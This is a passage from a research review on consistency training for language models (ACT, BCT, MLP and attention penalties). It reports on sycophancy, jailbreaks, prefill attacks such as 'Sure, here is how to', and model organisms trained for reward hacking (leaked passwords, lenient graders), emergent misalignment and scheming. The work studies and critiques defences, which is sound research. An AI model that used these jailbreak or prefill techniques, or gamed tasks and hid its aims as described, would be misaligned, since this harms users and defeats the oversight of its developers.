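Another approach compares gradients instead of activations. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.5 write each problem in four settings (mathematics, medicine, law and science) with the same logical structure. To shrink a weight's update when the four versions gave conflicting gradients, they multiplied the average gradient by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of the four gradients and τ is 0.5. A variance of 0 leaves the update unchanged, and a variance of 4 shrinks it to 14% of its size.

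Llama-2 7B, trained this way, answered 79.4% of questions correctly on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its activations also varied much less across the four versions, with a spread of 0.031 compared with 0.142, although no term in the loss penalized that spread. Cheng et al. call this spread the "Logical Consistency Score", but it measures invariance to subject matter.

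### Replacing the activations by hand

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of cue that turn a clean prompt into a wrapped one. One is a user's opinion, such as a mention that they like answer A to a multiple-choice question. The other is a jailbreak, text that disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. For example, it might tell the model to play a character who never turns down a challenge.

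Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. They padded the clean and wrapped prompts to the same length, then ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the clean question and stored its residual stream. Next, they ran the model on the wrapped question and replaced its activations with the stored ones. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the user always suggested a wrong answer.

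| Patching | Model avoids the suggested answer |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

The 86% is probably close to the best possible score. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the unmodified questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one about 13% of the time without a suggestion. Patching all layers therefore removed almost all of the effect of the user's remark. This is not very surprising, because a model with all its prompt activations replaced has in effect processed the clean prompt. Patching only one layer leaves the remark in the others, where it can still influence the response.

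### Training the model to do it alone

Patching is impractical in ordinary use, since nobody knows in advance what the clean version of a user's prompt would be. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead changes the weights so that the model produces the clean activations itself:

1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and record its residual stream. These recordings stay fixed throughout training.
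2. Run the model being trained on the wrapped prompt.
3. Find the longest sequence of tokens with which both prompts end.
4. At each of those tokens, in every layer, compute the squared distance between the two activation vectors.
5. Average the distances and adjust the weights to reduce the average.

In symbols, the loss is the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and shared tokens, where h₀ comes from the original model and h from the one being trained.

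The clean activations must stay fixed as the target. Otherwise, training might move them toward the wrapped ones and make the model sycophantic even when the user expresses no opinion. Suppose a vector is (5, 4) for the wrapped prompt and (3, 4) for the clean one. The gradient is twice the difference, or (4, 0), so training lowers the first number in the wrapped vector and leaves the second unchanged.

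Comparing only the shared ending still captures the effect of an earlier remark. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so a remark before the question changes the activations for the question's words, even though those words are the same in both prompts. When Irpan and colleagues compared all token positions in early experiments, training diverged. Comparing only the shared ending made training more stable. But if a jailbreak adds text at the end of the prompt, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. ACT was less effective against such jailbreaks, though it still reduced them.

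Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an output-level method that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. In BCT, the model answers the clean prompt and is then fine-tuned, with the ordinary next-token loss, to write the same answer after the wrapped prompt. BCT therefore trains on responses, while ACT trains on prompts, and neither needs labeled answers. The penalty weight was 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, because even small gradients from the activations could change the model's behavior a great deal.

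### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on questions from other benchmarks and tested them on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on unmodified questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
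| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

Both methods made the four Gemma models avoid the suggestion about 10 to 15 percentage points more often, with little effect on accuracy in most cases. But on Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved only about 40% of the improvement that full patching had shown to be possible.

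Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods are equally good against sycophancy doesn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model they tested. ACT's 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the untrained model, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Gemini had room to improve, because it picked the suggested answer in 14% of cases before training, and its ordinary errors should account for only about 3%, by the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B.

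The results also depend on the source of the target answers. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. BCT avoids this problem by using the model's own current answers. However, those clean answers must already be good, and they are not in the already misaligned models that Africa and Mani study.

### Disguised harmful requests

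For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that a model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, which gave 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. They tested the trained models on disguised versions of harmful requests from ClearHarm. They also tested them on harmless requests from WildJailbreak that look harmful, to see whether the models now refused too much. All figures are percentages.

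| Model | Harmful requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

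BCT was far more effective on every model, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. The training data may explain both results. It included only requests that the model refused in plain form, so every target response for BCT was a refusal, and the model may have learned to refuse more in general. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT, which doesn't train on responses, taught the models to recognize unsafe prompts, rarely mistaking harmless prompts for unsafe ones but missing many unsafe ones.

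Training Gemini with both penalties gave no benefit. Averaged over two test sets, the combined model answered 6.6% of harmful requests, compared with 5.7% for the model trained with BCT alone. BCT's gradient may have dominated because the ACT loss had a tiny weight.

### Matching the parts of each layer

ACT compares the residual stream, which attention and a small network both add to in every layer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced separate penalties for attention and the network in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

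The small network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), expands each token's vector into a longer one and then compresses it again. Researchers often interpret the numbers in the longer vector as features the network has detected. MLP consistency training penalizes the cosine distance between the clean prompt's longer vectors and the wrapped prompt's, averaged over layers and shared tokens.

Attention consistency training compares where each token gets its information. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own set of weights on the tokens it can draw on. If a head has weights p for the clean prompt and q for the wrapped one, the penalty is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over layers, heads and shared tokens. This divergence measures how far each set of weights lies from the midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

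JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.022. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. KL by itself becomes infinite if one prompt gives zero weight to a token that the other uses.

For both penalties, Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA additions to the attention weights and left the MLPs unchanged. The MLP penalty therefore works by changing what attention sends to the MLPs. The clean activations come from the model with the additions switched off, so the target is again fixed.

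They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The two middle columns of the next table show how much the user's suggestion still influenced the answer, where 1 means as much as before training and 0 means not at all. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users who stated their opinions in a different benchmark, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Training | Influence on MMLU questions | Influence on other questions | Agreement with users' opinions |
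|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| BCT | 0.95 | 0.78 | 78% |
| ACT | 0.03 | 0.04 | 80% |
| MLP | 0.10 | 0.19 | 84% |
| Attention | 0.09 | 0.02 | 84% |

The three representation-level methods almost eliminated the influence of a suggested answer but lowered agreement with users' opinions by only 6 to 10 points. Most of the invariance they taught therefore did not carry over to another form of the same problem. BCT's lower figure in the last column comes mainly from one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%.

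BCT's failure on suggested answers conflicts with the earlier study by Irpan and colleagues, where BCT worked about as well as ACT on Gemma 3 4B. On the same model, Gautam and colleagues measured an influence of 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after it. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and chose the best run. Gautam and colleagues trained small additions to the model for a single pass through 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that representation-level training is better, but it shows that this kind of training can work very well.

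Researchers also don't know which layers matter most. In one experiment by Irpan and colleagues, ACT worked less well when it could change only the second half of the network. Gautam and colleagues found that the MLP penalty worked best when they applied it to all layers, but the attention penalty removed the most influence on MMLU questions when they applied it only to the last quarter.

### Unclear jailbreak results

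Only attention consistency training had a clear average benefit on disguised harmful requests. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35% to 27% on ClearHarm and from 23% to 16% on a second test set, but it rose slightly on a third. Qwen3-4B got worse on ClearHarm despite the average improvement, answering only 6% of the requests before training and 27% after.

The study by Gautam and colleagues offers no usable evidence about ACT on jailbreaks. Their summary table gives ACT's attack success rates on the three test sets as 25%, 23% and 36%, and they write that attention consistency training and ACT performed about equally well. But they state in the caption of a more detailed table that they did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks. ACT's three figures are identical to BCT's and match the averages of BCT's results for the individual models, so they are probably BCT's figures, entered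 twice by mistake.

BCT had no effect on average, but it greatly reduced successful attacks in the earlier study. The two teams used different training data and amounts of training, so this result doesn't show that BCT fails against jailbreaks in general.

### When there are no clean activations to match

Representation-level training needs a clean activation to compare with each wrapped one, and some problems don't provide it. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here is how to", and the model continues from there. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so words in the response can't affect the prompt's activations. Those activations are identical with and without the attack, so the distance between them is already zero and training can't reduce it.

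BCT works on the response, where the attack has its effect. It reduced the extra compliance that prefills caused from 52 percentage points to zero in Llama-3.1 8B, and from 36 to zero in Gemma 3 27B. Consistency training may not account for the whole reduction, because Gautam and colleagues also trained the models on example refusals. They also report a reduction to zero with the MLP method, but only when it was combined with BCT.

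ACT's penalty was zero for prefill attacks, so training should have left the models unchanged. But Gemma's extra compliance rose to 80 points, and Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. Gautam and colleagues don't explain either change, and something other than the consistency penalty must have altered the models.

Representation-level methods have a related difficulty with long conversations. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, simulated users rejected every response from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, and its replies became increasingly distressed. By the last turn, 62% of its replies to everyday requests and 89% of its replies to math puzzles showed high distress. BCT reduced both figures to zero. With the three representation-level methods, they were between 85% and 95%.

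In this case the clean prompt contains only the original question, with nothing that corresponds to the model's earlier replies or the user's rejections. The penalty therefore doesn't specify what the activations should be when the model responds calmly to rejection. BCT specifies the response directly. Its targets were the model's own answers to the original question, but another model rewrote some of them to adjust the tone, so BCT received guidance that the other methods did not.

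In a third test, harmless facts about a person's life led the model to speak as that person. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, such as a dictator or a fictional villain, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model spoke as that figure 93% of the time. The researchers trained on facts about Hitler and tested 44 figures.

| Training | Adopts a harmful figure's identity | Alignment score with benign figures (0–100) |
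|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 96 |
| MLP | 0% | 60 |
| Attention | 49% | 98 |

BCT and the MLP method worked on all 44 figures, but the MLP method lowered the quality of the model's answers when the facts described someone like Einstein. Gautam and colleagues argue that BCT taught the model a general resistance to taking on other identities. However, the training questions included all four test questions, so the model may have learned good answers to those four and repeated them regardless of which facts came first.

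### Transfer between problems

If consistency training taught models to ignore irrelevant context in general, training on one problem should help with others. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. In the table, lower is better in every column, and distress is an average rating from 0 to 10.

| Training | Influence of suggestions | Harmful requests answered | Distress | Extra compliance from prefills |
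|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLP method, on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT, on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT, on repeated rejection | 0.94 | unclear | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on sycophancy made prefill attacks less effective but made the model show more distress when rejected. It had almost no effect on how the model responded to disguised harmful requests, although Gautam and colleagues list an improvement on jailbreaks among their findings.

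BCT on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, distress and the effect of prefills, but did not reduce jailbreaks. These improvements are hard to explain as transfer of a skill learned from jailbreaks, since the model shows no sign of having learned that skill. They could also come from a more general effect of fine-tuning, but the table has no ordinary fine-tuning baseline to test this.

The remaining cell is unclear because the study contradicts itself. In the main text, Gautam and colleagues report that training on repeated rejection raises the success rate of harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87. They attribute this to the model learning to stay calm and keep helping, even when it should refuse. In an appendix, they report the same numbers as a rise in the refusal rate and call it an improvement in safety. Until they correct one of the two passages, the result can't be used as evidence of either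 harmful or helpful transfer.

Other tests of the same BCT model give better evidence of harm. The researchers put facts about five harmful figures before or after a question and rated the answer's alignment from 0 to 100. BCT raised the average score from 53 to 63 when the facts came first, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after the question. The model also became more likely to accept a misleading argument. Gautam and colleagues conclude that it had learned to cooperate politely with whatever the user says, which is a good response to empty complaints but not to wrong arguments.

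### Do the methods make the same change inside the network?

BCT and ACT can lead to similar answers through different internal changes. Irpan and colleagues tracked the losses of both methods while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. During BCT, the model became better at giving its clean answer to the wrapped prompt, yet its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. ACT brought the activations together but hardly reduced BCT's loss.

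Gautam and colleagues repeated this experiment with all four methods. Training on any of the three representation-level penalties also reduced the other two, while BCT reduced mostly its own loss.

They then compared the directions of the changes, again in Gemma 3 4B, by subtracting the original model's activations from each trained model's on the same prompts and averaging the differences. At layer 13, the average shifts for the three representation-level methods pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's shift was almost at right angles to them at that layer, and at layer 28 it pointed partly the opposite way, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning did not produce the shared direction.

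Some of this similarity follows from the design, because all three penalties change the attention weights to bring the model closer to the same fixed run on the clean prompt. If the vector entering an MLP matched its clean counterpart exactly, everything inside that MLP would match too. Still, the results suggest that the penalties led to similar partial solutions, which the design didn't guarantee.

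Two further experiments tested whether the changes affect the answers. In the first, the researchers copied one activation vector from the ACT-trained model into the original model at layer 26. This produced the correct answer in 78% of the cases where the original model gave the user's wrong answer and the trained model did not. But layer 26 is late in the network, and the copied vector may already contain the trained model's answer by then, so the experiment doesn't show where the network stops following the user.

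In the second, they added a method's average shift to the original model at one point, then subtracted the shift's effects from the residual stream at a later layer. For all four methods, including BCT, this removed almost all of the shift's influence on the answer. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the methods all act through the residual stream. This is almost inevitable in a transformer, because each layer passes on its results by adding them to that stream.

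The claim that BCT writes a different direction has a more serious weakness. Gautam and colleagues studied the directions only in Gemma 3 4B, where their BCT run barely changed sycophancy. BCT's shift may differ from the others because it didn't fix the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues provide better evidence of a real difference, because BCT did reduce sycophancy in their version of the same model while the activations moved apart. But they measured distances, not directions. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a complete causal mechanism or shown that the pattern holds for other problems and model families.

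### From invariance to logic

Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's response. Neither team asked its trained models about a statement and its negation, or about a premise and its consequence. A model that ignored everything except the question could do very well on their sycophancy tests and still contradict itself on every negation.

Learning to ignore context could make a model worse at logic. "I think a penguin can fly" should not affect the answer to "Can a penguin fly?", but "Assume that all birds can fly" should. Both sentences come before the question and look like part of a wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. They tested knowledge and refusals, not reasoning from premises.

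For many logical relations, identical activations are also the wrong target. *CausalSim*, a benchmark for language models, pairs "A implies B" with "B implies A". The two statements use almost the same words, but one can be true when the other is false, so a penalty that makes their activations more similar would train the model to confuse them.

The same applies to negation. In the earlier two-number example, "Paris is in France" had activations of (2, 5) and its negation had (−2, 5). A suitable penalty would preserve this difference by using the mirror image as its target:

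penalty = ‖h(not A) − [h(A) − 2w(w · h(A))]‖²

Here w is the truth direction, with length 1. The penalty is zero for (2, 5) and (−2, 5). Neither ACT nor the MLP and attention methods use a target of this kind. It would require a truth direction that works for every subject in the training data, and it would have to be applied to the right layers. The layer-by-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues suggest that a penalty on early layers might act before the network has combined the "not" with the rest of the sentence.

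Ordinary distance penalties suit contraposition better, because a statement and its contrapositive mean the same thing. But the network must process both negations before it can represent the two statements alike, so the choice of layer matters here too.

Existing tests could show whether training on activations improves a model's logical consistency. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's comparisons for three properties. Commutativity means the verdict doesn't depend on which item comes first. Negation invariance means asking which item is worse gives the reverse of asking which is better. Transitivity means a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Only commutativity resembles the invariance that ACT and BCT train, and a model trained to ignore the order of two items could still fail the other two tests.

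## When does training for agreement strengthen bad behaviour?

Most consistency training uses a model's own behaviour as the target, so it could reinforce any fault already present in that behaviour. Africa and Mani tested this by deliberately giving models faults and measuring each one before and after consistency training.

### Four faults and seven methods

Researchers call models with deliberate faults model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Africa and Mani made 108 of them from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to have one of four faults:

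- Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for, such as writing code that only outputs the answers to known tests. In other test tasks, a model could choose a lenient grader or exploit a leaked password.
- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that develops from training on a narrow bad habit. The training data contained risky financial advice, and the test asked unrelated questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband.
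- Sycophancy, in this study, means confirming a user's wrong answer about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The roughly 20 training examples showed only users who were right, and the models learned to agree with everyone.
- A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but not in general. Here, every restaurant review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The test used reviews that broke this pattern.

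Five of the seven consistency methods turn a model's own answers into training data. The model answers a set of new prompts, the method selects or alters the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
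- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when it reasons step by step or answers in a structured format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft and keeps the revision.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer.

The other two methods are ACT, which trains a model to produce the same activations for a wrapped prompt as for the clean one, and BCT, which does the same for responses.

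Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682. The tables list 80 runs each for ACT and BCT, while the text gives a combined total of 80.

### What happened to each fault

The first row of this table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training. The other rows give the average change in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
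|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |

Every method reduced reward hacking and most reduced emergent misalignment, but all except diverse decoding increased sycophancy. ACT produced both the largest drop in reward hacking and the largest rise in sycophancy.

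Africa and Mani also report the share of runs in which each fault became rarer, because results varied widely between runs. Across all methods and model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. Sycophancy didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%, which include any runs with no change. Some models may have started with sycophancy so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

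The reported effect on spurious correlations is neutral, but this is an average across methods whose results differed. ACT made the models rely more on the word "ambiance" and BCT made them rely on it less, although neither result was statistically significant.

Africa and Mani call a method non-neutral for a given fault if it changes the fault's rate by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, four of the seven methods are non-neutral for reward hacking, four for sycophancy, three for emergent misalignment and two for spurious correlations. This is the main claim in the title of their paper as listed by the machine learning conference ICML, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*. But many kinds of fine-tuning would probably also count as non-neutral, so the direction of a change is more informative than whether one occurred.

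The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. After training, the models averaged 28% (ACT) and 26% (BCT) on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On GPQA, a harder exam that also has four options per question, they averaged 5% and 1.5%. Scores so far below guessing suggest the models often gave no usable answer. Such a model would be bad at exploiting a coding task, and it might confirm a wrong divisor because it can't work out the right one.

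Irpan and colleagues found little loss of MMLU accuracy with the same two methods, so the damage is not inevitable. The capability figures may also be unreliable, because the average MMLU accuracy for the same 482 runs of the other five methods is about 52% in the table sorted by method but about 33% in the table sorted by model.

Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests where a higher score means more harmful help. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. In one appendix, they treat higher scores as safer and present this as an improvement, but that reverses the benchmark's scale.

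A starting score near zero is odd for models that had just learned to misbehave. StrongREJECT gives credit only for answers that are compliant, specific and convincing, so the first round of fine-tuning may have left the models unable to give any useful answers. Part of the later rise could then be recovered ability rather than a new willingness to do harm.

### When choosing the best answer raises the risk

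Some consistency methods sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a theorem about when this makes misaligned answers more common.

Suppose a method samples k answers to a prompt and chooses the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random answer, and a larger k never lowers that risk. If η never rises with the score, the chosen answer is at most as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and a larger k never raises the risk.

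In the proof, the chosen answer's risk is the average of η over the highest of k independent scores, which tends to be higher than a single score. If risk rises with score, choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore can't make the risk lower than for a single answer.

Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single random answer is misaligned with probability

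0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

With four answers, the method has to keep a low-scoring one only if all four are low, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The risk is therefore

0.9375 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 0.4 = 0.5875

Choosing the better of two answers raises the risk of a misaligned answer from 50% to 55%, and choosing the best of four raises it to 58.75%. As the number of answers grows, the risk approaches a limit of 60%. If the high-scoring answers were the safer ones, with 40% misaligned instead of 60%, choosing the best of four would lower the risk to 41.25%.

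The theorem describes the answers that a method selects as training data. It doesn't predict how a model will behave after training on them, which is what the experiments measured.

### Why selection is probably not the main cause

To see whether the theorem explains their results, Africa and Mani sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score and measured how often each group was misaligned. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For diverse decoding on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it ranged from 47% to 56%, so no choice of k could change the rate among the selected answers by more than 9 points. But each group combines answers to many prompts, and the theorem applies to one prompt at a time, so opposite trends on different prompts could cancel out.

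The clearest exception was reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the highest-scoring answers hacked less often than the lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani link this pattern to amplification, but their theorem predicts a reduction. Reward hacking in that model fell by 14.9 points on average.

They also measured reward hacking in the basic Llama-3.1-8B with k from 1 to 16. At k = 1 there is nothing to select, yet self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22%, more than at any larger k. Self-confidence reduced it by 17% at k = 1 and by 19.5% at its best setting, k = 4. Diverse decoding reduced it by about 15% at k = 1 but increased it at k = 2 and k = 4.

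These percentages are probably relative to the starting rate of 22.78%, because a related experiment with the same starting rate includes a fall of 39%, which would be impossible in percentage points. A relative fall of 22% is only about 5 percentage points. The experiment suggests that suppression doesn't require selection, but the effects are too small and irregular to show which k is best.

The strongest evidence comes from a control called greedy self-training, in which the model writes one answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and then trains on those answers without scoring or filtering. In tests on four models with five random seeds each, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding did not reduce reward hacking significantly more than the control did. Diverse decoding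 reduced it by a significant 28.9 points more than the control in a paired comparison, so the control doesn't explain the largest effect among the five answer-based methods.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. In a supporting experiment, they replaced half of the training answers with another model's. The fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39% when the new answers came from a similar 8-billion-parameter model, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when they came from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The source of the answers therefore seemed to matter more than their quality. However, the two starting figures, 19.5% and 24.9%, should be equal because neither involves any replacement, so part of the difference is noise.

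The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results at k = 1. Africa and Mani define the shift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training answers and the model's own output. If a model trains on unselected samples of its own output, that divergence should be close to zero. Lower sampling temperatures and the score tags in self-rewarding would produce some shift, but it is unclear why that shift should reduce reward hacking. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal account.

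### Why sycophancy may be different

Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average with greedy self-training but rose with most of the other methods. From this, Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the increase.

The best evidence that training for agreement can strengthen bad behaviour comes from multi-view consistency. Like the control, this method trains the model on its own greedy answers, but it discards those that the model doesn't repeat in another format. In the paired comparison, sycophancy rose by 7.2 points more with this filter than without it. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and it was the only significant result among several such comparisons.

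Not all the methods that amplify sycophancy choose between candidates. In the main experiments, self-refinement only rewrites a draft and self-rewarding only adds a score. Diverse decoding does choose between candidates, and it was the only method that lowered sycophancy on average.

Choosing answers with an outside model gave a similar pattern. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained to score responses, to pick the best of several answers for further training. When Africa and Mani tried this with an independent reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

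They suggest that training for agreement strengthens bad behaviour that stays the same across tasks and weakens bad behaviour that varies. A sycophantic model can always agree with the user and offer praise, whereas reward hacks differ from task to task, so the training should reinforce sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. To test this, they compared the answers of two Llama models of different sizes to the same prompts. The models' answers diverged about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy.

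This comparison is weak evidence. It measures agreement between two models, not how stable one model's answers are when the prompt changes. Also, the sycophancy prompts are all about greatest common divisors, while the reward-hacking tasks vary widely, so the reward-hacking answers could differ more simply because the tasks do.

### The conflict with the results of 2025

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT generally made models less sycophantic, but in Africa and Mani's experiments both methods increased sycophancy on average. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, so the training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani used model organisms that were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues had similarly noted that consistency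 training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour.

Gautam and colleagues provide further support, using models that had a deliberate fault but behaved well on clean prompts. They fine-tuned three models on harmful data under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the harmful behavior. After this training, called inoculation prompting, the models misbehaved when the instruction was present and rarely otherwise. The researchers then used BCT to train the models to answer with the instruction as they would without it. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero with the instruction and remained near zero without it. So a deliberate fault doesn't by itself make consistency training backfire, and the quality of the clean answers seems to matter more.

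It is less clear that this explains the rise in sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's example of a training pair, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user opinion for the model to agree with. The model could still answer wrongly or add needless praise, and counting such answers would directly test the explanation.

The two studies also implemented ACT differently. Irpan and colleagues kept the clean activations fixed. Africa and Mani describe recomputing them at each training step, apparently from the model being trained, so the training target can change. ACT also compares activations only on the text that both prompts share at the end, and the clean and wrapped prompts in Africa and Mani's example share almost none. These differences, or the possible loss of general ability, could have contributed to the opposite results.

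Africa and Mani also compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version turned into an assistant by instruction tuning. They gave both versions of Llama-3.1-8B the sycophancy fault and then applied the five answer-based methods. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base model but changed by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that learning from human feedback, which is part of instruction tuning, protects against amplification.

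The contrast is large, but it comes from 25 runs on each of two versions of one model, and it doesn't include ACT or BCT. It is also hard to interpret without each version's starting rate. If the instruction-tuned model began close to 100%, it had little room to get worse, and if it began much lower, it may never have acquired the fault. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training and test for it again afterward, even in instruction-tuned models, since the protection may vary between training recipes.

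### How far the results reach

All four faults were induced by fine-tuning, sometimes with very little data, so they may be easier to remove or reinforce than faults that arise in ordinary development. The sycophancy fault is especially narrow, and its score does not distinguish sycophancy from poor arithmetic, since either could lead a model to confirm a wrong divisor.

Africa and Mani's significance tests also treat the runs as independent, but many runs share a model organism. The 174 sycophancy runs, for example, come from at most 27 model organisms, because they applied several methods to each one. The very small p-values for each fault therefore overstate the evidence.

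GPT-4o judged emergent misalignment and sycophancy, and automatic judges also scored some of the reward-hacking tasks. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and ratings below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani varied this cutoff between 20 and 40 for a subset of 75 runs, and misalignment still fell in at least 96% of them. The finding is therefore not sensitive to the cutoff, but this check doesn't test whether the ratings were right.

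Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones. Reward hacking fell in the smaller models, but in the 70-billion-parameter models it rose by an average of 23 points and fell in none of the 10 runs. Emergent misalignment fell in all 10 of its runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 22.2 points. The 10 runs for each fault tested five methods on only two models, with one random seed each. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, but they didn't test this.

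They also didn't test scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well while it expects to be watched. They expect scheming to be a coherent fault, like sycophancy, and therefore more likely to survive consistency training or grow stronger.

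## What are the loopholes and costs of a consistency penalty?

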